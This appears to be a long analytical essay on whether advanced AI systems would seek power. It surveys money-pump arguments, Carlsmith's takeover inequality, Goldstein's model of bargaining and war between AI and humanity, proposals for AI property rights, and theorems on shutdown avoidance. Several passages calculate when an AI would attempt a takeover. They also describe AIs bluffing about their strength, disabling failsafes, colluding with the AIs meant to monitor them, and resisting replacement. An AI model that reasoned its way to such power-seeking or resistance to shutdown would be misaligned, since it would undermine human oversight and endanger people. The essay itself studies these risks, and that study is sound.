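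He thinks the approach might work, but that it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs cleverer than us to turn down power for reasons we don't understand. So the strongest version of Thorstad's point has a serious practical problem. A scruple can stop an AI from seeking total control even if its goals are imperfect, but only if the scruple holds when the AI could succeed, and developers can't safely test that in advance.

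### Whether an advanced agent must maximise

All of this matters less if advanced AIs would inevitably become maximisers of some simple goal. The usual argument that they would comes from Omohundro and relies on the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Philosophers call a series of trades that exploits such preferences a money pump.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) regards a 2022 treatment by Johan Gustafsson as the most extensive version of the argument. Gustafsson begins with completeness, the requirement that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. He uses completeness to argue for three more requirements. Transitivity rules out preferences that go round in a circle. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed. Independence means that if you prefer one option to another,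 you should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. An agent that meets all four requirements acts as if it maximised expected utility.

Completeness is easy to doubt. A museum director may have no preference between restoring a painting and buying a sculpture, even with a £10 discount on the restoration. If the director were exactly indifferent, the discount would make the restoration preferable. Suppose the director has arranged the restoration at the lower price. Someone offers the sculpture in exchange, and the director, having no preference, accepts. Then someone offers the same restoration at full price in exchange for the sculpture. The director again has no preference and accepts, ending up with the original restoration but £10 worse off.

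The director can avoid this by remembering what has already happened. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, has defended a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. The director gave up the restoration at the lower price, so the policy forbids accepting it later at the full price. The director keeps the sculpture and loses nothing, without having to decide which of the two is better. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Sami Petersen developed this reply formally in a 2023 proposal, with a rule of choice that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

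If these replies work, an agent can avoid this sort of exploitation without being a maximiser. It might have no preference between gaining control of a city and not gaining it, and it wouldn't need to form one to avoid being money-pumped. But incomplete preferences don't guarantee restraint, since the same agent might clearly prefer to control the city's power stations. The replies remove one reason to think that every advanced AI would be a maximiser, but they don't settle what an AI that isn't a maximiser would want.

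Adam Bales makes a different objection, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* endorses. Even if perfect rationality required maximising expected utility, doing so might take an agent a lot of effort for little benefit. A plan made up of thirty yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion versions, and each further decision doubles the number. An agent that compared them all could waste more time than the best plan would save, so it may do better with rules of thumb. This is a strong reason to think no real AI will be an exact maximiser, but a weaker reason to think an AI won't seek power. An AI would not need to compare a billion plans to notice that money and computers are useful, and rules of thumb such as "get more resources while they are cheap" could lead it to seek power much as a maximiser would.

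Some critics go further and argue that "maximiser" excludes nothing. Any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximises a utility function that ranks that behaviour highest. If so, we can't predict whether an AI will seek power just from knowing that it maximises utility. *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a forum essay, uses a similar point to argue that most possible minds are not maximisers in the usual sense, even if some utility function fits each of them. It accepts that maximisers of simple utility functions would seek resources. As with the orthogonality thesis, a claim about most possible minds is weak evidence about the ones that companies will build.

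Grace had answered this objection a year before publishing the counterarguments above, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021). She distinguishes behaviour that an observer can describe as coherent from an agent that is coherent. An agent has something like preferences inside it, and its behaviour can fail to fit them. Suppose a robot plans using a stored instruction to keep a room tidy, but tips the bin out onto the floor every evening. An observer could say that it maximises the number of evenings on which it does this, but the robot would still be failing by the standard it uses to make its plans.

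Grace also describes two ways that real AIs could become more coherent. An AI might notice that its preferences conflict and try to reform them, or the people and training methods that produce AIs might favour coherent ones because they are more successful. The second route supports MIRI's prediction that training on long, difficult tasks will produce single-minded systems. If a company rewards an AI only for finishing the job, an AI that never stops for anything else will tend to score higher than one that does. But developers can also penalise an AI for finishing the job by forbidden means, so selection for success favours single-mindedness only to the extent that developers fail to do this or the AI can hide what it did.

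### Weaker kinds of goal-directedness

Grace argued in a 2021 essay that there is a pressure towards coherence, but doubted in the 2022 essay that it is strong enough to matter. No physical machine can maximise exactly, so Grace calls anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser a "pseudo-agent", and arranges pseudo-agents on a scale. The scale starts with an ordinary thermostat, followed further along by one that also opens and closes the windows and, near the far end, by a system that upgrades the house, pays for research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

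Many useful machines could stay near the thermostat's end of the spectrum. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that together could keep a house tidy. Nothing in the robot searches for new ways to do this, so it would not discover that money or political influence might help. It also would not try to make itself more coherent, unless one of its reflexes happened to lead it to.

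A more sophisticated AI might run a supermarket chain at a profit. It could forecast sales and make strategic plans without ever thinking of building technology to manipulate everyone's brain, because it behaves like a person trying to make a supermarket profitable, and such people don't do that. This example is harder to accept than the household robot, because an AI that plans far ahead and meets many surprises can't rely on a fixed stock of responses. The more freely it searches for solutions, the more likely it is to find that gaining power is one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that companies will pay for this freedom.

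Grace replies that companies will also pay to avoid it. If maximisers tend to cause disasters when their goals are slightly wrong, they will cause smaller problems for their owners long before they cause large ones. Many employers already prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. Grace therefore expects the market to settle on AIs that achieve much of what their users want without too many side effects. But users will care most about the side effects they suffer themselves, so Grace expects companies to build AIs with more agency than would be best for society. Market pressure would not rule out an AI that served its owner well while quietly gaining power over everyone else.

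An incoherent AI that tried to reform itself might not become a maximiser either. Grace gives the example of a mind that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it ranks oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences still form a circle, so it is no more coherent than before. Grace thinks changes like this are probably rarer than changes that help, but nobody knows how real systems would behave.

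A mind that rewrites itself might also change its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and then stops wanting them. It makes no more paperclips, but this does not frustrate any goal it still has. But the AI still wants paperclips when it decides whether to change, and it can foresee that changing would mean fewer of them, so a maximiser would refuse. An AI that is not yet a maximiser might not look ahead in this way, and if it lost interest in its goal, it would have no further use for the power it had gained in pursuing that goal.

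Grace's essay changes the question from whether there is pressure towards maximising to how strong it is, how quickly it acts, and how close to a maximiser an AI must be before it is dangerous. Grace thinks humans may not be very close to being maximisers, but are already close enough to be alarming. If so, even sceptics should worry, because AIs could stop well short of perfect coherence and still be a threat.

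### Whether the idea is too vague to use

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) makes the most sweeping of these criticisms. It is an October essay by a forum contributor who admits to not being an expert. Arepo compares instrumental convergence to other broad predictions that people made before they had any evidence, and says that such predictions have rarely come true. Arepo also thinks people use the term so vaguely that it may never have amounted to a real prediction about the world, and suspects that no definition could fix this. Arepo thinks that even on the most favourable reading, the idea describes the behaviour of actual AIs badly. The essay criticises recent uses of the idea, including its application to the Hugging Face attack, in which AI agents under test broke into a platform for sharing AI models.

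The charge that the idea is murky has some force against writers who jump from "power would be useful" to "AIs will take over". But the confusion seems fixable, since Thorstad's three claims are each clear enough to be true or false. Tarsney, who formalized the idea, concluded that it contains at least an element of truth but may have limited use in prediction, because we can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power. This criticism is about how informative the idea is, so it presupposes that the idea is coherent.

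The comparison with past predictions is a reason to start out doubtful, but it can't settle a case where we have arguments to examine. Evidence about present AIs bears more directly on Bostrom's thesis, but the thesis concerns intelligent agents with final goals, and many present systems may not be such agents. Defenders can therefore explain away a failed prediction by saying the system was not yet capable or coherent enough. This is fair only if they also say how capable or coherent an AI must be before the prediction applies, and Arepo is right that they seldom do. Arepo also worries that the idea has encouraged warlike and nationalistic attitudes. That would be a good reason to use the idea carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the idea is true.

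Even if the sceptics are right that rational agents need not seek total control, an AI might seek it irrationally. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training could make a model inclined to seek power for no instrumental reason, either because training rewarded such behaviour or because the model took on the character of someone who behaves that way. Present models may be excellent at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a step serves a larger plan. A power-seeking model like this could take dangerous actions in a bid for power that had no plausible chance of success. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from AIs that seek power rationally, and recommends paying more attention to limiting what AIs can do, whatever they want.

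## The view that it depends on the odds and on the alternatives

A hopeless bid for power would be a mistake by an AI's own standards, but some bids would make sense. Those who think the answer depends on the odds and the alternatives have tried to work out which ones.

Carlsmith sets out this view most fully in a February 2025 essay. He thinks people often leave the idea of instrumental convergence too vague, and that he did so in earlier work. Like Thorstad, he thinks the usefulness of power is not enough to show that an AI would seek it.

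### What must be in place before an AI seeks power

Carlsmith sorts the conditions for dangerous power-seeking into agency, motivation and incentives. To meet the agency conditions, an AI must be able to search through plans, compare them and carry one out, and planning must actually drive its behaviour. A language model might be able to plan without its output coming from a plan. The AI must also stick to its plan long enough to finish it, and it must consider plans that involve gaining power.

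To have a motive to seek power, the AI must care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computers, but it might not have time to break into them and use them.

Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions, and that companies will build more that do. He is less sure about long time horizons. He sees no strong commercial case for an AI that cares about the unlimited future, and many useful jobs are short. But a customer might want an AI to manage a pension or help a company grow over five years. An AI could also acquire a long horizon by accident, for example if it was told to be harmless and took that to include preventing harm in the distant future.

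He focuses mostly on the incentive conditions. His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how satisfied she is with her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure.

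Suppose her job is worth 50 to her, life as a rich fugitive 80 and prison −100, and she counts the lying and stealing as a loss of 25 whether or not she succeeds. At even odds, the theft is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (−100) − 25 = −35, less than her job. With a 95% chance of success it would be worth 46, still slightly less than her job. If success were certain, it would be worth 55 and she would steal, unless a pay rise had made her job worth 60.

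The pay rise works without changing her character. Carlsmith calls this option control, meaning control over what an agent can do and what each choice leads to. Changing what the agent wants is motivation control. Societies use both against crime, by making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. He thinks AI researchers have focused too much on the extremes, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or safeguards that would hold however bad its motives were.

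### The takeover inequality

We can make the same comparison for an AI choosing between an attempt at total control and its best peaceful alternative. If p is the probability that the attempt succeeds, the AI makes it only if

p × (value of control) + (1 − p) × (value of failure) > value of the best peaceful alternative.

Any dislike of the steps involved reduces the left-hand side.

Suppose an AI would hold 1% of all resources if it stayed peaceful. A successful takeover would give it everything, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, as an AI that wants titanium cubes might, then control is worth 1 to it, peace 0.01 and failure 0. It would attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success was above 1%. At 2%, the attempt would be worth twice as much to it as peace, despite a 98% chance of losing what it has.

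Now suppose the AI has a satiable goal, and values a share r of all resources at r/(r + 0.001). One per cent is then worth 0.01/0.011, or about 0.909, while everything is worth 1/1.001, or about 0.999. The AI makes the attempt only if 0.999p is greater than 0.909, so it needs a chance of success above about 0.91. The answer also depends heavily on how much the AI would get peacefully:

| Share the AI would hold peacefully | Chance of success needed if value is proportional | Chance of success needed if the goal is satiable |
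|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |

A satiable goal makes an AI cautious only if the AI can satisfy that goal peacefully. People who built such an AI but allowed it almost no resources of its own would lose most of the safety that its modest goal could have given them.

Economists would call this AI risk-averse about resources, because it can prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble that would give it more on average. The prospect of a bad enough failure can also deter an AI that is not risk-averse. Suppose the AI with proportional values expects that, if it failed, its makers would build a successor to undo everything it had worked for. If it values that outcome at −1, it needs a chance of success above 50.5%, instead of 1%, to prefer the gamble.

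The inequality also helps to assess Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that one insatiable goal among a hundred is enough to make an AI want everything. Suppose an AI peacefully holds half of all resources and gives 99% of the weight to the satiable goal and 1% to a goal with no limit. With the satiable goal alone, it would need a 99.9% chance of success for a takeover to be worthwhile. Adding the limitless goal lowers that to 99.4%. The argument therefore makes little difference unless a takeover is almost certain to succeed.

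### Easy takeovers and hard ones

Carlsmith calls a bid for power easy if it is highly likely to succeed, and non-easy if it has a real chance but could well fail. Much of the classic literature concerns a superintelligence that could very easily take over the world by many different routes. When success is nearly certain, the AI can almost ignore how bad failure would be. Its inhibitions matter less too, because with so many routes it can probably find one they allow. A slight preference for the world under its control over the best peaceful alternative is then enough for it to choose takeover.

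Thorstad's objection still applies here, because an AI that cared enough about people keeping their power might not have even a slight preference for control. But the risk of failure no longer deters the AI. When a takeover could well fail, by contrast, a slight preference for control is little evidence that the AI would attempt one, and we have to know its values and options.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have an easy route to control if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. But by the time it arrived, slightly weaker AIs would have helped improve computer security, and some might be monitoring the superintelligence. Competing developers would have powerful AIs too.

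This protection consists largely of other AIs, which could also fail. They might join the AI they were supposed to watch, or each stop following instructions without coordinating. AIs trained in similar ways might well have the same faults. Carlsmith thinks simpler systems could provide some of the protection, since an AI can check code for security flaws without caring about the distant future. But he still expects the default path to lead to what he calls global vulnerability, where people keep their power only because AIs choose not to take it or because active restrictions stop them.

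### Why rivals usually make a deal

So far the peaceful alternative has had a fixed value for the AI, but other people can raise that value by offering the AI more. They have a reason to do so if an attack would hurt them. Countries are often in this position, and most of their conflicts do not end in war.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies a bargaining model to AI from a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose an AI and humanity both want a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI has a 70% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the AI and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to humanity. The AI should accept any peaceful share above 0.6, and humanity should accept any deal that gives the AI less than 0.8, because that leaves humanity more than 0.2.

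Any division that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better for both sides than war. This bargaining range is 0.2 wide, which is the amount a war would waste. Goldstein instead treats the loss from war as a fraction of the pot. If the odds are the same and war destroys a fifth of the pot, the range runs from 0.56 to 0.76.

These figures assume that both sides value resources in proportion to their amount. The satiable AI from the table would settle for far less. With a 70% chance of winning, it would prefer 0.25% of the pot to a war, even if the fighting itself did it no harm.

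Peace is thus possible even if the AI's goals are useless to humans and the AI is more likely than not to win. But Goldstein thinks the risk of war is substantial. Like realist theories of states, he focuses on the relative power of the two sides rather than the personalities of their leaders. A deal requires the sides to agree roughly on the odds and to trust each other to keep their word, and he thinks both would be unusually difficult between humans and AIs.

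### How a deal breaks down

Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 90%, while humanity puts the AI's chance at 50%. The AI will accept no less than 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the pot, and humanity will give up no more than 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. No division is now acceptable to both, although fighting still wastes 0.2 of the pot. The bargaining range disappears whenever the AI's estimate of its own chances exceeds humanity's estimate of them by more than the share of the pot that fighting wastes.

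The two sides can't always solve this by sharing what they know. If an AI has found a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, it could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but the grid's operators would then repair it. Both sides also have a reason to bluff, and bluffs may be especially effective here because people know so little about what AIs can do.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect disagreement about the odds. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win one. Biological weapons might be useless against machines. People cannot easily inspect an AI's plans, and its behaviour may change in unfamiliar conditions. He also expects many people to assume that AIs will never be more than docile servants. Anyone who thinks humanity is certain to win will see no reason to negotiate.

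Uncertainty alone does not rule out a deal. Both sides might be unsure of the odds and still reach similar estimates, and if each underestimated its own strength, the bargaining range would be wider than usual. War becomes more likely when both are too optimistic. Goldstein's case therefore depends less on how hard the odds are to estimate than on his claims that people would be overconfident and that AIs would interpret the same evidence differently.

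A deal can also fail when both sides know the odds, if the odds are about to change. In a simple example, there are two periods, each with a pot worth 1, and the winner of a war in the first period takes both pots. The AI has a 30% chance of winning now but will have a 90% chance later. Each side still loses 0.1 if they fight. If humanity attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If humanity waits, the AI can use the threat of war to demand at least 0.8 of the second pot. Humanity then gets at most all of the first pot and 0.2 of the second, a total of 1.2, so it does better to attack.

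The AI loses from this as well, because a war now is worth only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it. The AI would be willing to let humanity have the first pot and to promise humanity 0.4 of the second. Humanity would then get 1.4 and the AI 0.6, and both would be better off than if they fought. But in the second period, the AI could get at least 0.8 by breaking its promise. Humanity can foresee this, so the promise is worthless unless somebody can enforce it.

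Goldstein mentions historical cases that seem to fit. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a shift in the balance of power, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 because it feared Russia's growing strength. He expects AI to produce larger and faster shifts. More data and computing power have made AIs steadily more capable, sometimes with sudden jumps in particular skills, and AIs that help improve other AIs could speed this up.

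A smaller shift does less damage. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 50%, humanity could get up to 0.6 of the second pot, so peace could be worth up to 1.6 to it. Goldstein therefore proposes capping increases in AI capabilities and measuring those capabilities better, so that both sides know the odds more accurately.

Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker from then on, and people could use the switch to demand further concessions. If people allowed an AI to improve itself, they would be in a weaker position at the next negotiation. Even a compromise that allowed only a little self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

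A war that did start might also be harder to limit. Human enemies often observe limits they never negotiated, such as stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to recognise the same boundary. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, which would make it harder to find limits that apply to both sides. Goldstein suggests that giving AIs some physical territory, or letting them take part in democratic politics, might help.

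### Property and contracts for AIs

Even if nobody could enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs, courts might be able to enforce smaller agreements. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who damage them. Their aim is to protect humans, and their argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

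Under current law, an AI is property. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, a company that owns it has a strong reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. If the AI resists, the courts and the police will side with the company. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

Salib and Goldstein model the resulting conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whether the other attacks (1,000 instead of nothing) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

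Salib and Goldstein argue that a law against deleting AIs would mostly take from people what it gives to AIs. For example, an AI that people force to work for them would need a payoff of more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to rebellion, while people would need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer forcing the AI to work to leaving it alone. Both can be satisfied if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. People might also repeal the law once it became expensive, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to attack first.

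Trade gives the two sides more to divide. In the model, each side gains 3 from every contract that both honour, so after 1,667 contracts each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. Courts can enforce contracts of this size, but they could not enforce a promise not to overthrow humanity, because no working court would remain once it was broken.

This calculation assumes that an agent values later gains as much as earlier ones. If the agent discounts later gains very slightly, trade just needs more rounds to catch up with attack. Salib and Goldstein say this is generally the effect of discounting, but with a larger discount trade never catches up. If each round is worth 0.1% less than the one before, for example, a gain of 3 per round for ever adds up to only 3,000, which is too little. For trade to be worth more than attack, the discount must be below 0.06% per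 round. If a round takes a day, an agent could discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer trade. If a round takes a year, very few agents would be patient enough.

Trade also does not remove the fear of attack. A side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total to each side, either side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance above one in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this problem and think granting AIs rights would help by showing them that people intend to cooperate.

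Evidence from human conflicts makes it plausible that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the opportunity to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these findings concern people with broadly similar abilities, so they are weak evidence about a trading partner that might soon be far more capable than we are.

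An AI could take part in this trade whatever its goals were. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to discover prime numbers. It may be better than any human at maintaining its own computers, but controlling repair robots would take computing power that it could use to find more primes. It therefore hires people to maintain the computers and gives them in return something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine. This works even if the people don't care about prime numbers and the AI doesn't care about health. Companies with their own goals already do business with people in much the same way.

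The example relies on comparative advantage, which MIRI rejects as a protection for humans. Salib and Goldstein agree that the protection can fail. If a shortage of computer chips limits the AI's search for primes, the AI can pay people in energy and still gain, because people do not need those chips to live. If a shortage of energy limits the search, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". A more intelligent AI would not necessarily be more likely to do this, since it might build fusion reactors and no longer be short of energy.

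They would withhold some rights that people usually consider basic. A right to privacy would let an AI hide its strength, which would make it harder to agree on the odds of a war. A right to reproduce would let it create a vast population by copying itself, and a right to self-improvement could quickly change the balance of power.

### When victory costs almost nothing

A deal is attractive because both sides lose something by fighting, but a superintelligence might be able to win while losing almost nothing. Suppose its chance of victory is 99.9% and war would destroy value equal to 0.05% of the total at stake for each side. Both sides would then prefer a deal to war if it gave the AI between 99.85% and 99.95% of the total, leaving humanity between 0.05% and 0.15%. Humanity's share shrinks toward zero as victory becomes more certain and war less destructive.

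How bad that would be depends on the total resources being divided. A tenth of one per cent of the Earth's land is roughly the area of Nepal. The same fraction of all the stars an AI could reach would be more than enough for humanity, but people would have no way to make the AI hand it over. A satiable goal does not help much at these odds either. As the table shows, an AI with a 99.9% chance of success would attack unless it could peacefully hold about half of all resources.

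Goldstein accepts this limit and compares the most unequal cases to people stepping on ant-hills. Salib and Goldstein say of AIs that can reliably overpower humanity, "We are dead either way", whether or not the AIs have rights. Their proposal is meant for a broad middle range of AIs that have some chance of defeating humanity but would run a serious risk or suffer serious losses in trying.

They think even a very powerful AI could fall within this range. To win a war with almost no losses, it would need cheap weapons that killed people but left useful resources intact, and that worked before people could destroy those resources themselves. Humans could keep the AI's losses high with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. If this destroyed a tenth of what the AI hoped to gain, victory would be worth at most 0.9 of the total to it, and people could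 bargain for up to about a tenth. But an AI capable of such an easy victory might be able to disable the system first.

Rights could also help an AI to outgrow the middle range. It might trade peacefully, use its earnings to become more powerful, and attack once it no longer needed or feared people. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights an AI in the middle range would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. They accept that the later conflict could be worse, because humanity might have had some chance of winning the earlier one. To prevent this, they would ban AIs from investing in weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. Heavy penalties for breaking these bans would have some effect, because an AI with property has something to lose.

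Their reply depends on the assumption that the AI would otherwise have attacked. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of conflict to resolve, and they acknowledge that other models are possible. If an AI without rights would have kept obeying, giving it rights might make a manageable system dangerous. The two-period problem also returns, because people who expect an AI to grow rich and then attack have a reason to revoke its rights early, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack sooner.

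### Bids for power that make no sense

All these calculations assume that an AI compares its options sensibly, so they leave out the misguided power-seeking that worries Taylor. Suppose an AI's real chance of taking control is one in a million. If it values resources in proportion to their amount and would peacefully hold 1% of them, it has no good reason to try. But it will try if it wrongly believes its chance is 5%. An AI with a trained inclination to seek power might try regardless of what it believed about the odds. The inequality would predict peace in both cases if we used the real odds and counted only the resources at stake.

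Offering such AIs a better deal would not reliably protect people. Raising the peaceful share to 10% would restrain the AI that overestimates its chance of success at 5%, but not one that puts it at 50%. People might not know how badly an AI had misjudged the odds, and an AI with a fixed inclination to seek power might ignore the offer.

An AI that seeks power irrationally might shut down a hospital's computers as the first step in an unworkable takeover plan, and the patients would be in just as much danger as if the plan had been sound. Option control is more promising than offering the AI a better deal, because it can block a harmful step whether or not the AI has a good reason to take it. Taylor thinks the same precautions might also help people prepare for later AIs that seek power rationally.

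## What the theorems about power-seeking prove

To use the takeover inequality, we have to know what an AI values, and nobody knows what a future superintelligence would value. Several researchers have tried to get around this by asking what an agent with random values would probably do.

Suppose an agent can reach any of nine outcomes if it stays on, but only a single, different outcome if it shuts down. It gives each of the ten outcomes a random value, independently of the others. Its favourite is equally likely to be any of the ten, so nine in ten such agents would rather stay on, though none of them has a survival instinct.

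This result depends on there being ten outcomes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite. If the nine behind the wide door differ only in the colour of a carpet, and the agent doesn't care about carpets, it effectively faces two outcomes and is equally likely to prefer either door. The published theorems are far more sophisticated, but most of them rest on a similar count and have similar weaknesses.

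### A world of rooms and rewards

The best-known theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They use a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems with numerical rewards. In this model, the world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which takes it to another state, possibly with some randomness. Every state has a reward, which the agent collects on each visit. A policy assigns an action to every state.

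Later rewards can count for less than earlier ones. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full value, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. An agent that stayed forever in a state with a reward of 1 would collect a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The closer the rate is to 1, the more patient the agent. A policy is optimal if it collects the largest discounted total.

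The main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter the left room, enter the right room, or shut down permanently. It can't return from either room. Each room has an entrance and two other states that the agent can move between. In the right room, it can also stay in either of those two states permanently. In the left room, it can stay in only one of them and must leave the other after one step.

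Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there. They calculate how much reward an optimal policy could collect from that state under each reward function, and average the results. They leave out the current state's reward, since the agent can no longer affect it, and rescale the average so that it stays finite for very patient agents.

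If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward. Each of the two inner states of the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The left-hand state where the agent can settle has a power of about 0.59 with a discount rate of 0.9. This is less than 2/3 because the agent can collect the other state's reward only every second step, even when that reward is higher.

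The measure assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. By this standard, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of ticket would win. Turner and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest a variant that counts only the policies an agent would find. Under the variant, an agent can become more powerful just by learning how its world works.

### What "most" means

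There are infinitely many possible reward functions, so nobody can count the ones that favour survival. The theorems instead take any single reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The game can end with a ghost killing Pac-Man, or with Pac-Man surviving to eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and one of the survival endings gets it in the other four.

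A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffles support the claim as contradict it. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows a tie.

According to the first main theorem, states with more options have more power under most reward functions. One state has more options than another if everything the agent could do from the second has a counterpart in the first, once we relabel some states. According to the second theorem, if two actions lead to separate regions, and one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, then entering the larger region is at least as good for most reward functions. This holds at every discount rate, provided the agent can reach those regions only by those actions.

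The proofs pair up reward functions. If a function makes going left better than going right, swapping the reward of each left-hand state with that of its counterpart on the right produces a function that favours going right. This is because the agent can now collect on the right whatever it could have collected on the left, and can collect no more on the left than it could on the right before. Every function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so functions that favour right cannot be in the minority.

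If rewards are independent and random between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, going right is best about 47% of the time, going left 29% and shutting down 24%. Shutdown isn't rare in this example, but it becomes rarer as the number of alternatives grows. If Pac-Man could settle in any of a thousand other final states by avoiding the ghost, dying immediately would be best for only about one random reward function in a thousand.

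An optimal policy does not always move to the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues give a case where one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second move is better two-thirds of the time. Similarly, a central railway station can give a traveller access to more places than a country road does, even if going through it would be a detour on most journeys.

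"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes that patient optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. It also conjectures, going beyond its theorems, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. It states explicitly that it does not prove that superintelligent AIs will seek power.

### Agents that are not optimal

Later theorems relax the assumption of optimality, since few trained systems are optimal at anything difficult. Turner and Tadepalli replace it with retargetability, which means roughly that we can take any setting that leads a decision-making method away from power and swap parts of it to get others that lead towards power. If each setting that leads away from power yields *n* that lead towards it, and no two share any of these, then the settings that lead towards power outnumber the rest by at least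 *n* to one. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

A learning algorithm's retargetability depends partly on its ability. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player explores a temple. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, is so bad at exploring that it never learns to leave the first room, whichever items the designers reward. A better explorer will leave the room if the most valuable item lies outside. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. They add that this need not worry us if the agent's goals are good, or if retargeting changes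 its immediate actions but not the outcomes it aims for.

### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney wanted results that assumed less about an agent's goals and environment. The agents in Turner's model collect rewards as they go, and a theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumes a world divided into regions, with particular rules for how resources grow. Tarsney's agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes, and it can value those outcomes in any way.

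From any point in the series, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over the final outcomes. Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility, but we know almost nothing about its utility function. We assume that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely a function is, that we can't rule out any kind of function in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. If two options are equally good, it picks one at random.

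Tarsney then compares a stronger and a weaker position in four ways:

| Relation | What the agent can do in the stronger position | Which position a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Everything it could do in the weaker one, and something more | Probably the stronger, but not certainly |
| Interiority | Everything it could do in the weaker one, with room to spare in every direction | The stronger, with probability 1 |
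| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | The stronger at least half the time, and sometimes exactly half |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, once we relabel the outcomes | Probably the stronger, but not certainly |

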